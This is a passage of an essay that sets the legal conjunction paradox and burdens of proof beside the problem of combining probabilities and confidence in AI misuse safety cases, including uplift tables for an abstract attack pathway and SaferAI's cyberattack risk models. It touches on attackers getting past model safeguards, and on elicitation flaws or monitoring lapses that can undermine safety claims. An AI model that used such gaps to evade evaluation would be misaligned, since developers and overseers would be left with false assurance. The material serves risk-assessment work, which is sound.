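Allen and Lively reject both arguments. Jurors do not judge independently, since they hear the same evidence and the judge tells them to listen to one another and try to agree. In many trials, a single judge decides without a jury. If the jurors' shared estimates are 0.70 and 0.60, the theorem at most gives a reason to trust those estimates, and their product is still 0.42. The average of 0.75 is only a guess, because all the jurors might put both elements between 0.51 and 0.70, and even 0.70 for each gives a product of 0.49.

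These objections seem to defeat Levmore's argument as a general solution. Agreement among jurors can still be informative, but it does not help much against a mistake they all share. For example, a convincing witness who is lying may fool twelve jurors as easily as one.

### Comparing explanations

Allen's own theory, known as relative plausibility, is that jurors compare the explanations the two sides offer and, in a civil case, decide for the more plausible one. The defendant usually offers an explanation too, and it also depends on several facts that could be wrong, so the conjunction problem affects both sides. The parties also tend to agree on most of what happened, and if they dispute only one fact, multiplying the probabilities makes little difference.

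This seems to describe many trials well, but it is less convincing when the defendant does not rely on a single account. In the example, the plaintiff's account (0.42) is more probable than the account in which the defendant was negligent but did not cause the harm (0.28). Schwartz and Sober reply that a defendant does not have to choose between "I was not negligent" and "I did not cause the harm". Either would defeat the claim, so the jury may add the probabilities of all the ways the claim could fail, which total 0.58. The jury is then back to asking whether the plaintiff's claim is more likely than not.

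A defendant may also offer no explanation. Schwartz and Sober imagine a patient who blames a stroke on a cholesterol drug. The manufacturer offers no other cause and argues only that the patient's experts used an unreliable method. A jury that agrees can find for the manufacturer. Allen accepts that such cases occur but predicts that defendants who offer no competing explanation almost always lose. The evidence for this prediction is informal, and even if the prediction is true, it does not settle how a jury should decide the exceptional case.

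### Necessary but not sufficient

The simplest answer is to drop the rule that proving each element is enough to win. Schwartz and Sober, developing an argument that the law professor Dale Nance made in 1986, say that a plaintiff must prove both each element and the claim as a whole to the standard. Checking the elements is still useful, because a claim cannot be more probable than its least probable element. If the probability of causation is 0.40, the jury can reject the claim without considering the other elements.

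On this view, the plaintiff in the example loses if negligence and causation are independent. That may seem harsh, but Schwartz and Sober argue that elements are rarely independent. A careless act makes an injury more likely, and evidence that a robber threatened someone often helps to show that the robber had a weapon. The general rule for two facts is:

```
P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)
```

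If the probability that the defendant caused the harm is 0.60, and the probability of negligence given causation is 0.90, the whole claim has a probability of 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. This is above 0.5, so the plaintiff wins. Dependence between the elements does not always keep a claim above that threshold, but the usual presentation of the paradox assumes independence, which often makes the problem look worse than it is.

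This answer is logically the best, since it needs no new theory of probability and does not let a plaintiff win with a claim that is probably false. Even Allen tends to agree that proving the elements is necessary but not sufficient. But Allen thinks the plaintiff must also offer a better explanation than the defendant's, rather than show that the whole claim has a probability above 0.50.

### What judges tell juries

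Whether courts already follow this approach depends partly on how judges instruct juries. Schwartz and Sober examined model instructions from 55 US jurisdictions (states, the District of Columbia and federal circuits). Some had instructions for only civil or only criminal cases, so there were 47 civil sets and 45 criminal sets. The paradox appeared in 11 of the civil sets and 15 of the criminal sets, because they told jurors to find for the plaintiff or the prosecution if each element met the standard of proof.

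Civil jury instructions in the District of Columbia require a verdict for the plaintiff if the plaintiff proves each element of negligence. The federal Fifth Circuit's model criminal instructions require jurors to be convinced of each element before they convict, but do not state that this is enough for a conviction.

Allen and Lively had looked at a smaller selection of instructions and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found none that plausibly required jurors to consider the probability of all the elements together, although they could not determine the position in New Hampshire. Both pairs of researchers agree about places such as Illinois, where the instructions direct a verdict for the plaintiff once each element is proved. They differ mainly over instructions that require proof of each element and add nothing further. Allen and Lively think these plainly tell the jury to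 decide element by element, while Schwartz and Sober think they leave room for a judgement on the whole claim.

Schwartz and Sober had to interpret some ambiguous wording in their survey. They read "each" and "every" as referring to separate elements but accepted that "all" might mean all of them together. They used only instructions that were readily available online, and trial judges do not always follow model instructions. Some civil courts also give jurors a form with a separate yes-or-no question for each element. A juror who answers "yes" to every question has no obvious place to record a doubt about the whole claim.

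The survey shows that American law does not impose the paradox everywhere, but it does not show that courts avoided it on purpose. Schwartz and Sober doubt that many of the people who wrote the jury instructions were thinking about probability. They also know of no study showing that juries find for plaintiffs who proved each element but not the whole claim. Many scholars believe that jurors judge the whole story regardless of the instructions.

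### What jurors have to agree about

Courts also have to decide which facts count as elements. A prosecutor may allege several ways the defendant committed a crime, and different jurors may believe different ones. American courts require jurors to agree on each element, but not on the means, which are alternative ways of satisfying one element.

The Supreme Court explained the difference between an element of a crime and the means of committing it in *Richardson v. United States* (1999), using the example of a robbery statute that requires force or the threat of force. Some jurors might think the robber used a knife and others a gun, but that doesn't matter as long as all of them are sure that the robber threatened force. Likewise, a single juror can be sure there was a weapon without being sure which kind.

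Richardson had led a Chicago gang that sold drugs. The federal offence of running a "continuing criminal enterprise" required a continuing series of drug violations, and the government presented evidence of more violations than it needed. The trial judge told the jurors that they had to agree that Richardson had committed at least three violations, but not on which three. The Supreme Court held that each violation was an element, so the jurors had to agree on the particular violations. The Court feared that jurors who heard about a great deal of bad conduct might otherwise convict without agreeing on anything specific he had done.

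The result was different in *Schad v. Arizona* (1991). The prosecution argued that Edward Schad had committed first-degree murder either by planning the killing or by killing during a robbery. The judge did not require the jurors to agree on one of these theories, so in principle six could have accepted only the planning theory and the other six only the robbery theory. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, and the four-justice plurality accepted that Arizona could treat the two theories as alternative means of committing one crime.

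The plurality and Justice Scalia, who supplied the fifth vote, agreed that this freedom has limits. Scalia wrote that a state could not charge someone with assaulting either one person on Tuesday or another on Wednesday and let the jurors split between the two. But he thought the long history of treating both kinds of killing as one crime was enough to uphold the Arizona rule. The dissenters thought the two theories had different elements, since a charge of planned killing requires proof of a state of mind that a charge of killing during a robbery does not.

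*Richardson* and *Schad* do not conflict, because the Court was interpreting a federal statute in the first and considering what the Constitution allows a state to do in the second. Both decisions depended largely on how the legislature had defined the crime. Jurors can combine different accounts to satisfy an element that the statute defines broadly, but they have to agree on one account if it defines the element narrowly.

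### Scotland's demand for a second source

American law sets how convincing the proof of an element must be, but one witness can usually supply it. With a few exceptions, such as minor traffic offences, Scots criminal law also requires at least two independent sources for each crucial fact, so a court cannot convict on the word of a single witness, however credible. The jury must still be satisfied beyond a reasonable doubt.

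The crucial facts are that somebody committed the crime and that the accused was that person. The second source can be someone other than an eyewitness, such as a doctor who describes an injury that fits the victim's account or a forensic scientist who matches a fingerprint. A confession also needs support from another source. Under the *Moorov* doctrine, from a 1930 case, the victims of separate offences can corroborate one another if the offences are similar enough and close enough in time and circumstances to form a single course of conduct.

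Until 2023, Scottish courts in some cases applied the corroboration rule to the separate elements of a crime. This caused particular difficulty in rape cases, where there are often no other witnesses. If a friend had seen the complainer in distress soon afterwards, the friend's evidence could corroborate the lack of consent. Under *Smith v Lees* (1997), it could not corroborate the complainer's account of the physical act, so the prosecution needed other evidence of the act.

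In October 2023 seven judges of the High Court overruled *Smith v Lees*. They held that the prosecution needs corroboration that the crime took place and that the accused committed it, but not corroboration of each element. A complainer's distress, if someone else observed it, can therefore support the complainer's account of the rape as a whole. The prosecution still has to prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, but one source may be enough to prove some of them.

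A year later, nine judges went further and held that what a complainer told someone soon after the event can corroborate the complainer's evidence in court, including on who committed the crime. This overturned a rule from 1938. The person who heard the statement is a separate witness and can describe the complainer's condition at the time, but the accusation still comes from the complainer. The statement is therefore less independent than a fingerprint, because a complainer who named the wrong person at first could repeat the mistake in court.

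Scottish lawyers have long disagreed about whether to keep the corroboration rule. An official review in 2011 proposed abolishing it, but the government dropped the plan in 2015 after opposition from senior judges and others. By 2022, about two thirds of the judges who took part in a consultation favoured abolition. Critics say the rule is complicated and lets guilty people escape conviction for crimes committed in private. Its defenders see it as protection against wrongful convictions. Requiring a second source offers protection that a higher standard of proof may not, because jurors can be completely sure of a mistaken witness.

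### When the defendant has to prove something

For some defences, including self-defence in England, the defendant has only an evidential burden. If the defendant points to enough evidence to make the defence a real issue, the prosecution has to disprove it. A reversed burden is heavier, because the defence fails unless the evidence shows that it is true, usually on the civil standard of more likely than not.

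Which side has the burden of proof on a defence can change the verdict. Suppose the prosecution has proved every element of murder, the defendant raises a defence that would reduce the crime to manslaughter, and the jurors think there is a 45% chance that the defence is true. The jurors must convict of murder if the defendant has to prove the defence, but they cannot if the prosecution has to disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

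Legislatures could avoid the rule in *Winship* by turning elements into defences. Maine's definition of murder included malice, and its courts presumed malice unless the defendant proved that the killing had happened in the heat of passion after a sudden provocation. The Supreme Court struck down this rule in *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975) because the defendant in effect had to disprove part of the crime.

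Two years later, in *Patterson v. New York*, the Court allowed a very similar arrangement. New York defined murder as intentionally causing a death, without mentioning malice, and let a defendant reduce the crime to manslaughter by proving extreme emotional disturbance. The majority reasoned that the prosecution still had to prove everything in the state's definition of murder. Justice Powell objected in dissent that a legislature could now shift the burden just by rewriting the statute. The majority accepted that the Constitution limits this but did not say exactly where the limit lies.

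British courts look more closely at whether a particular reversal is fair. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords considered drivers who are in charge of a car after drinking too much. A driver can avoid conviction by proving that there was no likelihood of driving while still over the limit. The Lords upheld this burden, partly because drivers are in the best position to know what they intended to do. In a terrorism case decided at the same time, people accused of belonging to a banned organisation could avoid conviction by showing that they joined before it was banned and took no part in its activities afterwards. A majority held that the accused needed only to raise this as a real issue, because people who had done nothing blameworthy might otherwise go to prison for being unable to prove it.

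## How probabilities and confidence combine across steps

A safety case for misuse involves two kinds of probability, which people often confuse. One is the chance that an actor completes a step. For example, a novice might have a 5% chance of getting a dangerous product made. The other is the developer's confidence that a claim in the safety case is true, which is similar to a jury's confidence about something that has already happened. The developer might be 90% confident that the novice's chance is no higher than 5%.

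Barrett and colleagues explain the difference between probability and confidence with a weather forecast. If a forecaster's past predictions of sunshine were wrong one time in twenty, listeners can be 95% confident in a prediction of sunshine tomorrow, but that figure describes the forecaster's record rather than tomorrow's weather. Similarly, more testing may make a developer surer that the novice's chance of success is 5%, but it cannot lower that chance, which would take a less helpful model or something else that makes the step harder.

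### The chance of completing every step

To find an actor's chance of causing the harm, an analyst multiplies the chances at each step. Each figure has to be the chance for an actor who has already completed the steps before it:

```
P(harm) = P(step 1)
        × P(step 2, given step 1)
        × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)
        × P(step 4, given steps 1, 2 and 3)
```

The chance of success at a step, given success at the earlier steps, can differ greatly from the average chance at that step. Suppose one novice in ten has a talent for practical work and a 50% chance at each of two steps, while the other nine always fail at both. Averaged over all ten, the chance is 5% at each step, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25%. But anyone who completes the first step must be talented, and so has a 50% chance at the second. The true chance of completing both is 5% × 50% = 2.5%, ten times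 higher.

We can now add numbers to the invented example, assuming weaker actors than in the earlier comparison so that the model has room to help. The novice often fails at planning and usually fails to obtain the materials, and the trained actor fails at step 3 half the time.

| | Step 1: plan | Step 2: obtain materials | Step 3: get product made | Step 4: deploy | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
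| Novice without the model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Novice with the model | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.00525 |
| Trained actor without the model | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.162 |
| Trained actor with the model | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.233 |

The model gives no help with step 3, but the novice's chance of causing the harm still rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 190 because the improvements at the other steps multiply (1.4 × 3 × 1.25 = 5.25). A developer who tested only step 3 would correctly report no uplift there and could miss a fivefold increase in overall risk.

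Even if the model made every other step certain, the novice's chance of success could not exceed the 1 in 20 chance at step 3. An inability argument based on step 3 therefore supports the claim that the risk has this limit, but not the claim that the model leaves the risk unchanged. For a harm that kills thousands of people, 1 in 20 is far too high. The same argument would be much stronger if the chance at step 3 were 1 in 100,000.

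The trained actor's chance grows by a factor of only 1.4, but that is an increase of 7 percentage points, compared with less than half a point for the novice. Each attempt by a trained actor therefore adds about as much risk as 17 attempts by novices. If novices make more than 17 times as many attempts, they account for more of the added risk. A developer will worry about novices if it reports only the factor by which risk grew, or about trained actors if it reports only the increase per attempt. A safety case needs both figures and an estimate of how many people would try.

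The table keeps the novice's chance of success at step 3 fixed, which may slightly overstate the risk the model adds. Without the model, few novices obtain the materials, and those who do are probably more capable than most. If about four times as many obtain them with the model's help, the additional novices may be less likely to succeed at step 3. A developer who wants to rely on this difference needs evidence for it.

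A way around step 3 has a much larger effect. Suppose the model writes specifications good enough that a novice who uses the contractor has a 0.3 chance of getting the product made. The novice's overall chance becomes 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0315, six times the figure in the table and more than thirty times the figure without the model.

That calculation assumes the novice has to choose one route. Murray and colleagues treat this case separately from one in which an actor can try every route. If the novice could try both, the chance at step 3 would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.7) = 0.335, and the total would be about 0.035. They also warn against treating complete routes as independent when they share steps. For a trained actor who could try two routes at step 3, each with a 0.5 chance, treating the two complete routes as independent would give a total of 0.41 instead of the correct 0.35.

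For simplicity, Murray and colleagues leave out a term for routes that nobody has thought of, which effectively sets the chance of finding one to zero. A safety case should include this term, because even a 0.05 chance of success by an unlisted route would raise the novice's total from 0.00525 to about 0.055, a more than tenfold increase.

Small improvements also compound. If a pathway has six steps and the model raises the chance of success at each by a factor of 1.2, the chance of completing the whole pathway roughly triples (1.2⁶ ≈ 2.99). An improvement from 0.5 to 0.6 at one step is easy to miss in a test with a few dozen participants, so six tests could each find no significant uplift even though the chance of completing the pathway had roughly tripled.

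### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far to put real estimates into such a chain. The team, led by the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, modelled nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to a state stealing secrets. For each scenario, they estimated the yearly damage by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

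The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, and kept only the tactics whose failure would defeat the whole attack. The estimators gave the chance that each tactic would succeed, assuming the previous one had.

Asking about only the previous tactic saves a lot of work, and it gives the right answer if nobody can complete a tactic without completing all the earlier ones. But Murray and colleagues don't require their tactics to follow the order of a real attack, and where the order differs, this shortcut could miss some of the effect of shared skill. They also tied every estimate to a stated level of AI ability, which they think accounts for part of the remaining dependence.

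The study measured AI ability with Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. It then compared the damage in three situations. In the first, the baseline, AI gives attackers no real help. In the second, attackers have the best models of autumn 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. In the third, they have a model that can do every task in both benchmarks.

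Human experts estimated only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, with a best guess, a range and a level of confidence for each, and revise them after a group discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

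In seven of the nine scenarios, the models of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for amateur phishing. A model that could do every benchmark task increased it further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. In some scenarios AI mainly attracted more attackers, and in others it mainly improved their chance of success or raised the damage.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts predicted AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values that had raised the baseline average. The second reason is a side effect of the method, so these results are weak evidence that AI would make such attacks less harmful.

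Both human and simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Such gaps are likely because the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the correct figure. The totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low.

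Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, and they list many limits. Their models treat each tactic as a plain success or failure, although a clumsy success can cause an attacker trouble later. Experts have to give one figure for each tactic, even though an attacker may use it several times. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people). Data on failed attacks is scarce because attackers and victims tend not to publish it. The models also assume that attackers can get past an AI company's safeguards and that defenders don't adapt. These assumptions would tend to overstate the damage, while poor coverage of rare, extreme losses would tend to understate it. AI models have also improved greatly since the study.

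### How confidence in separate claims combines

None of these calculations shows how far to trust the figures that go into them. To study this, Barrett and colleagues used a method for building and checking safety cases from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The method offers two ways to calculate confidence in a conclusion that depends on several claims all being true.

The "product" method multiplies the confidence in each claim and assumes that the claims are independent. The "sum of doubts" method defines doubt as 1 minus confidence and adds up the doubts to get an upper bound on doubt in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts does not need it, because the bound already covers the worst case, in which no two claims are ever false together.

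An inability argument needs three claims about a step to be true: one about the actor's own ability, one about the model's help, and one about ways around the step. If the developer has 95% confidence in each claim, the three 5% doubts add up to at most 15%, so its confidence in the argument should be at least 85%. If the claims are independent, multiplying the three confidence levels gives about 86%.

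Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small part of a cyber safety case. Its conclusion was that a company would notice a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This required monitoring to detect the attack within a day, staff to update the safety case within five days, and the company to withdraw the model within one more day. Each of these three claims depended on evidence and on an assumption that the evidence was relevant. A further assumption linked the claims to the conclusion, making seven components in total. With illustrative figures for each component, the product method gave a confidence of about 20%, and the sum of doubts gave zero.

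Barrett and colleagues then asked what it would take to be 95% confident in the conclusion. If the seven components share the permitted 5% of doubt equally, each can have only about 0.7%, so the developer has to be about 99.3% confident in each one. Both methods give almost the same answer. These seven components were only a fragment of a safety case, and a full case with 50 components would require about 99.9% confidence in each. They expect such confidence to be extremely hard to reach for claims about how people and organisations will behave. The arithmetic is the same as in the conjunction paradox, but with many more parts.

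Both methods can also give a thorough safety case a lower score than a careless one, because every extra claim lowers the result. A developer can raise the score by leaving out an uncertain claim, but the safety case still depends on the unstated assumption behind it.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the two methods, no longer recommend either for general use, because both give very low figures and largely ignore how the argument works (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). They now choose the calculation according to why an argument has several claims. If each claim builds on the one before, they multiply conditional confidences, just as an analyst multiplies an actor's chances along a pathway. They think Barrett and colleagues' fragment is such a case because the company can only respond to an attack it has detected, so the product was the right method for it.

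If two kinds of evidence independently support the same conclusion, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts. In their hypothetical example, testing a program gives 95% confidence that it lacks a certain fault, and analysing its code gives 90%. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5% and the combined confidence is 99.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then allow for the possibility that the two methods are not independent. For a developer who is 90% confident that they are, the calculation is 99.5% × 90%, or 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding the second kind of evidence makes the case look weaker. That seems too harsh, because the developer would still have the test results even if the two methods shared all their blind spots. A weighted average of the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

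The developer can also combine confidence in a claim with the actor's chance of success. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong, and weight each by how likely it is. In the running example, suppose the developer is 90% confident that the novice has no good way around step 3. If that is right, the novice's chance of causing the harm is 0.00525. If it is wrong, the chance is 0.0315. The overall figure is:

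```
0.9 × 0.00525 + 0.1 × 0.0315 = 0.0079
```

The 10% doubt raises the estimated risk by half. It would matter even more if the developer made the stronger claim that step 3 was impossible for a novice. The estimated risk would then be about 0.003, all of it from the chance that the claim was wrong.

Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can gain confidence in a safety claim by weakening it. Few people would have much confidence in the claim that a model poses no cyber risk. A developer could be more confident that the chance of damage above a stated amount is no more than 1%. A weaker claim is often the better choice, but it helps only if the risk it allows is acceptable.

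### When one flaw undermines several claims

A developer may try to rule out two necessary steps on the same pathway, so that one backs up the other. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that each step is out of the actor's reach. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

But tests of both steps may depend on the same elicitation, which is the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the elicitation was poor, and that this would make both results worthless. To keep the total doubt about each step at 10%, the doubt from all other causes has to be about 5.3%:

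```
Doubt about one step     0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053          = 0.10
Doubt about both steps   0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053  = 0.053
```

The chance that both judgements are wrong is about 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent judgements. Almost all of it comes from the shared flaw. Ruling out a third step with the same elicitation would reduce the doubt only to about 5.0%, and no number of further steps could bring it below 5%. Improving the elicitation would help more, since lowering the chance that it was poor to 2.5% would reduce the doubt about both steps to about 2.8%. Evidence that does not depend on elicitation would also help, such as a record showing that the developer kept the relevant material out of the training data.

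Besides poor elicitation, tests of several steps could share other flaws, such as a wrong idea of what a novice can do or a faulty method of scoring answers. Safety cases are usually drawn as trees, with each piece of evidence on its own branch, which makes such links between tests hard to see.

*Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a real example in which someone discovered, after a company had issued a safety case, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, and those tests supported many parts of the argument.

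Their remedy is to label each piece of evidence with the people and equipment behind it, then calculate how confidence would change if one of them proved unreliable. They tried this on a fictional train control system whose safety case had 42 pieces of evidence. A program flagged one reviewer for approving a 29-page report in under three hours. The same reviewer had approved almost all the other test reports, and doubting those approvals cut confidence in the main claim by about 68%. An AI developer could do the same with the elicitation method, scoring system and model version behind each result.

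### Adding doubt over many pathways

The claim that a model is safe to release fails if the developer is wrong about any pathway that matters. Suppose the developer has identified 20 pathways and is 99% confident that each is out of reach. The chance that it is wrong about at least one could be as high as 20%, and is about 18% if the errors are independent. To keep that chance to 5%, the developer would need about 99.75% confidence for each pathway.

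A shared flaw has the opposite effect here. If the 1% doubt about each of the 20 pathways came from the same possible flaw in elicitation, the total doubt would be only 1%, because the developer would be either right about all 20 or wrong about all 20. The developer would still be wrong about 0.2 pathways on average, as with independent flaws, but all the mistakes would come at once.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a weighted average for an argument that divides a problem into separate parts, such as different hazards. With 99% confidence for each of 20 equally important pathways, the average would also be 99%. Averaging might suit hazards that a system meets by chance, but it doesn't suit misuse, because attackers can look for the pathway that the developer got wrong, however confident the developer is about the other 19.

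The number of pathways depends partly on how the developer divides them. Splitting one pathway into two adds no doubt, so the two halves should share the original 1%. Giving every pathway 1% by habit would make a detailed safety case look worse than a rough one. But a newly discovered pathway does add doubt, because the earlier total did not allow for it.

### Whether to put numbers on confidence

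Many safety engineers think these figures do more harm than good. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors had usually shown that their method gave a plausible answer in one example, without testing it in an experiment or against past cases.

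Graydon and Holloway also altered the inventors' examples to produce absurd results. With some methods, nineteen strong claims could hide one very weak one. An averaging method gave an overall figure of 72.5% for a strong claim at 95% and a weak one at 50%, but 90.9% when the strong claim was split into ten parts at 95% each. In another method, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%.

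Experts also find it hard to give consistent figures for the inputs. As Hobbs and colleagues note, software can turn several rough guesses into an average of 73.3662625%, when "about 75%" would be more honest. Barrett and colleagues tried having language models play a panel of experts, so that other people could reproduce the estimates. This may make the estimates more consistent, but they can still be wrong. Numbers can also lead people to disregard a justified warning. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how certain seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

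Bloomfield and Rushby reply that verbal estimates have also misled decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, reviewers first look for defeaters and check the logic, and they calculate confidence only if the argument passes, so a safety case with one very weak claim would be rejected before the calculation. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about vague wording in risk estimates. Later events can much more easily refute a prediction that AI will increase damage tenfold than a prediction of a "significant" increase.

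This reply deals with most of the absurd examples but not with the lack of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also illustrate their new method with invented figures and do not show that cases with high scores turn out to be safer. For catastrophic misuse, there are almost no outcomes to check estimates against, so a developer who reports 95% confidence cannot show that the figure is accurate.

The better argument for using numbers is that they let reviewers see which doubts matter most. Hobbs and colleagues treat their figures as starting points and check how much the result changes when they alter one. A reviewer can do this without trusting the original estimates. Someone who thinks the chance of poor elicitation is 10% rather than 5% can enter the higher figure and see that the doubt about both steps roughly doubles.

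## Whether the standard applies to every step, to one step or to the whole pathway

Calculations can show a reviewer which doubts matter most, but they cannot settle what the developer has to prove in the first place. There are three plausible rules:

```
(a) EVERY-STEP RULE   For every actor and every step, the model
                      gives no material help.
(b) ONE-STEP RULE     For every actor and every pathway, at least
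                      one necessary step stays out of reach, even
                      with the model's help.
(c) TOTAL-RISK RULE   Added up over all actors and pathways, the
                      extra harm from the model is below a limit.
```

Each rule sets the claim to be proved, but the standard of proof must be chosen separately. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes both in a sample argument, where tests show that a risk is below a threshold (the claim) within a statistical confidence interval (the standard). Somebody also has to choose the numbers that "material", "out of reach" and "limit" stand for.

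### No material help with any step

A developer who follows the every-step rule needs to know very little about attackers. If the model gives no help with any step by any route, it doesn't change any attacker's chance of success, whatever their skill. This holds even if the developer is wrong about which step is the bottleneck.

However, very few useful models could meet the standard at every step. A model that can organise a conference can also help an attacker plan. In the running example, the model fails because it helps the novice with every step except step 3, and it would still fail if nobody could complete step 3.

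A supporter of the rule can answer that help from the model is not material if any library also provides it. Similarly, the California law's definition of catastrophic risk, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), leaves out information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form.

That is sensible, but any rule that permits small amounts of help at each step lets them multiply. Suppose help counts as material only if it improves the chance of success at a step by at least a fifth. For the trained actor, the model improves that chance by 6% at planning, 17% at obtaining materials and 17% at deployment. The model passes at every step, yet the actor's overall chance rises from 16% to 23%. The same model fails for the novice, even though the novice's overall chance rises by less than half a percentage point. To keep the overall improvement across four steps below a fifth,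 the cut-off for each step would have to be under 5%, and few studies could detect an improvement that small.

The rule is too strict for some models and too lax for others. It works best for weak models, where a developer who finds that the model doesn't help with any step needs little further argument.

### One step out of reach

Under the one-step rule, the safety case rests on a single claim, so reviewers know what to challenge. In the running example, the obvious choice is step 3, getting the product made.

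The novice's 1 in 20 chance makes step 3 a bottleneck, but the step is still far from impossible. The model would meet the standard for the novice if the chance were something like 1 in 100,000.

The trained actor has no such step, and succeeds at step 3 half the time without any AI. Taken literally, the rule would prevent the release of every model, even one that is no help with misuse, because no model can make a step impossible for someone who can already do it. A developer therefore has to limit the rule to actors who already find some step out of reach, and show that it stays out of reach when they use the model. For all other actors, the developer needs to estimate how much the model helps.

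### One firm obstacle or several weak ones

The more serious objection is that the whole safety case depends on one claim, so that claim has to meet the standard for the pathway by itself. If the pathway requires 99.9% confidence, that step does too.

Alternatively, the developer can exclude two steps with less confidence in each. About 97% for each would be enough, but only if the developer can show that the two claims would not fail for the same reason, such as poor elicitation.

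A developer who cannot exclude any step may be tempted to argue that all of them are fairly hard, so an attacker is bound to get stuck somewhere. Suppose an actor with the model's help has a 0.3 chance at each of four steps. The chance of completing all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Compare this with a pathway where three steps are certain to succeed and the fourth has a 0.8% chance. The overall figure is the same, but it behaves differently if the actor can try each step five times, with each try independent:

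| | One try at each step | Five tries at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 0.3 each | 0.8% | 48% |
| One step at 0.8%, the others certain | 0.8% | 4% |

An attacker who keeps trying will get past several weak obstacles much faster than one strong one. Relying on several uncertain judgements calls for similar caution. If the developer is 70% sure that each of four steps is out of the attacker's reach, the chance of being wrong about all four is 0.8% if the judgements are independent, but it could be as high as 30% if the same flaw affects them all.

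Weak obstacles lower the total risk when few people try and those who fail can't easily try again, for example because they have run out of money or been arrested. A developer should count such obstacles when estimating total risk, but should not present them as ruling out the attack. If a hundred people each had a 0.8% chance of success, it would be more likely than not that at least one succeeded.

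### Total added risk

Anterola and colleagues give the total-risk rule its clearest mathematical form. For each pathway, they multiply the yearly number of attempts (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). They do this with and without AI, and add up the differences:

```
Added harm = sum over pathways of
             (N × P × h with AI)  −  (N × P × h without AI)
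```

This covers a model that merely draws in more attackers, which a developer could miss under both of the other rules. To apply it to the running example, suppose that two novices attempt the attack every year and one trained actor attempts it every ten years, with or without the model:

```
Novices           2.0 × (0.00525 − 0.001)   = 0.0085
Trained actors    0.1 × (0.233 − 0.162)     = 0.0071
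Extra attacks per year                      = 0.0156
```

That is about one extra attack every 64 years. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 a year, the added risk would be almost sixteen times the limit. Trained actors account for nearly half the total, although the model passed the every-step rule for them. If the model also doubled the number of novices who try, the novices' contribution would rise from 0.0085 to 0.019 extra attacks a year.

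Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call limits of this kind risk thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds concern harm itself, whereas a capability that looks dangerous may cause none. A risk threshold can also use one unit, such as expected deaths, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that companies do not spend heavily on one danger and neglect a worse one.

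Risk is hard to estimate, which Koessler and colleagues regard as the main argument against risk thresholds. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies have a reason to produce low figures. The uncertainty is large in the cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues, which starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An AI model that added $1 billion a year would increase the central estimate by 0.2%, too little to detect in the totals. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support any numerical threshold.

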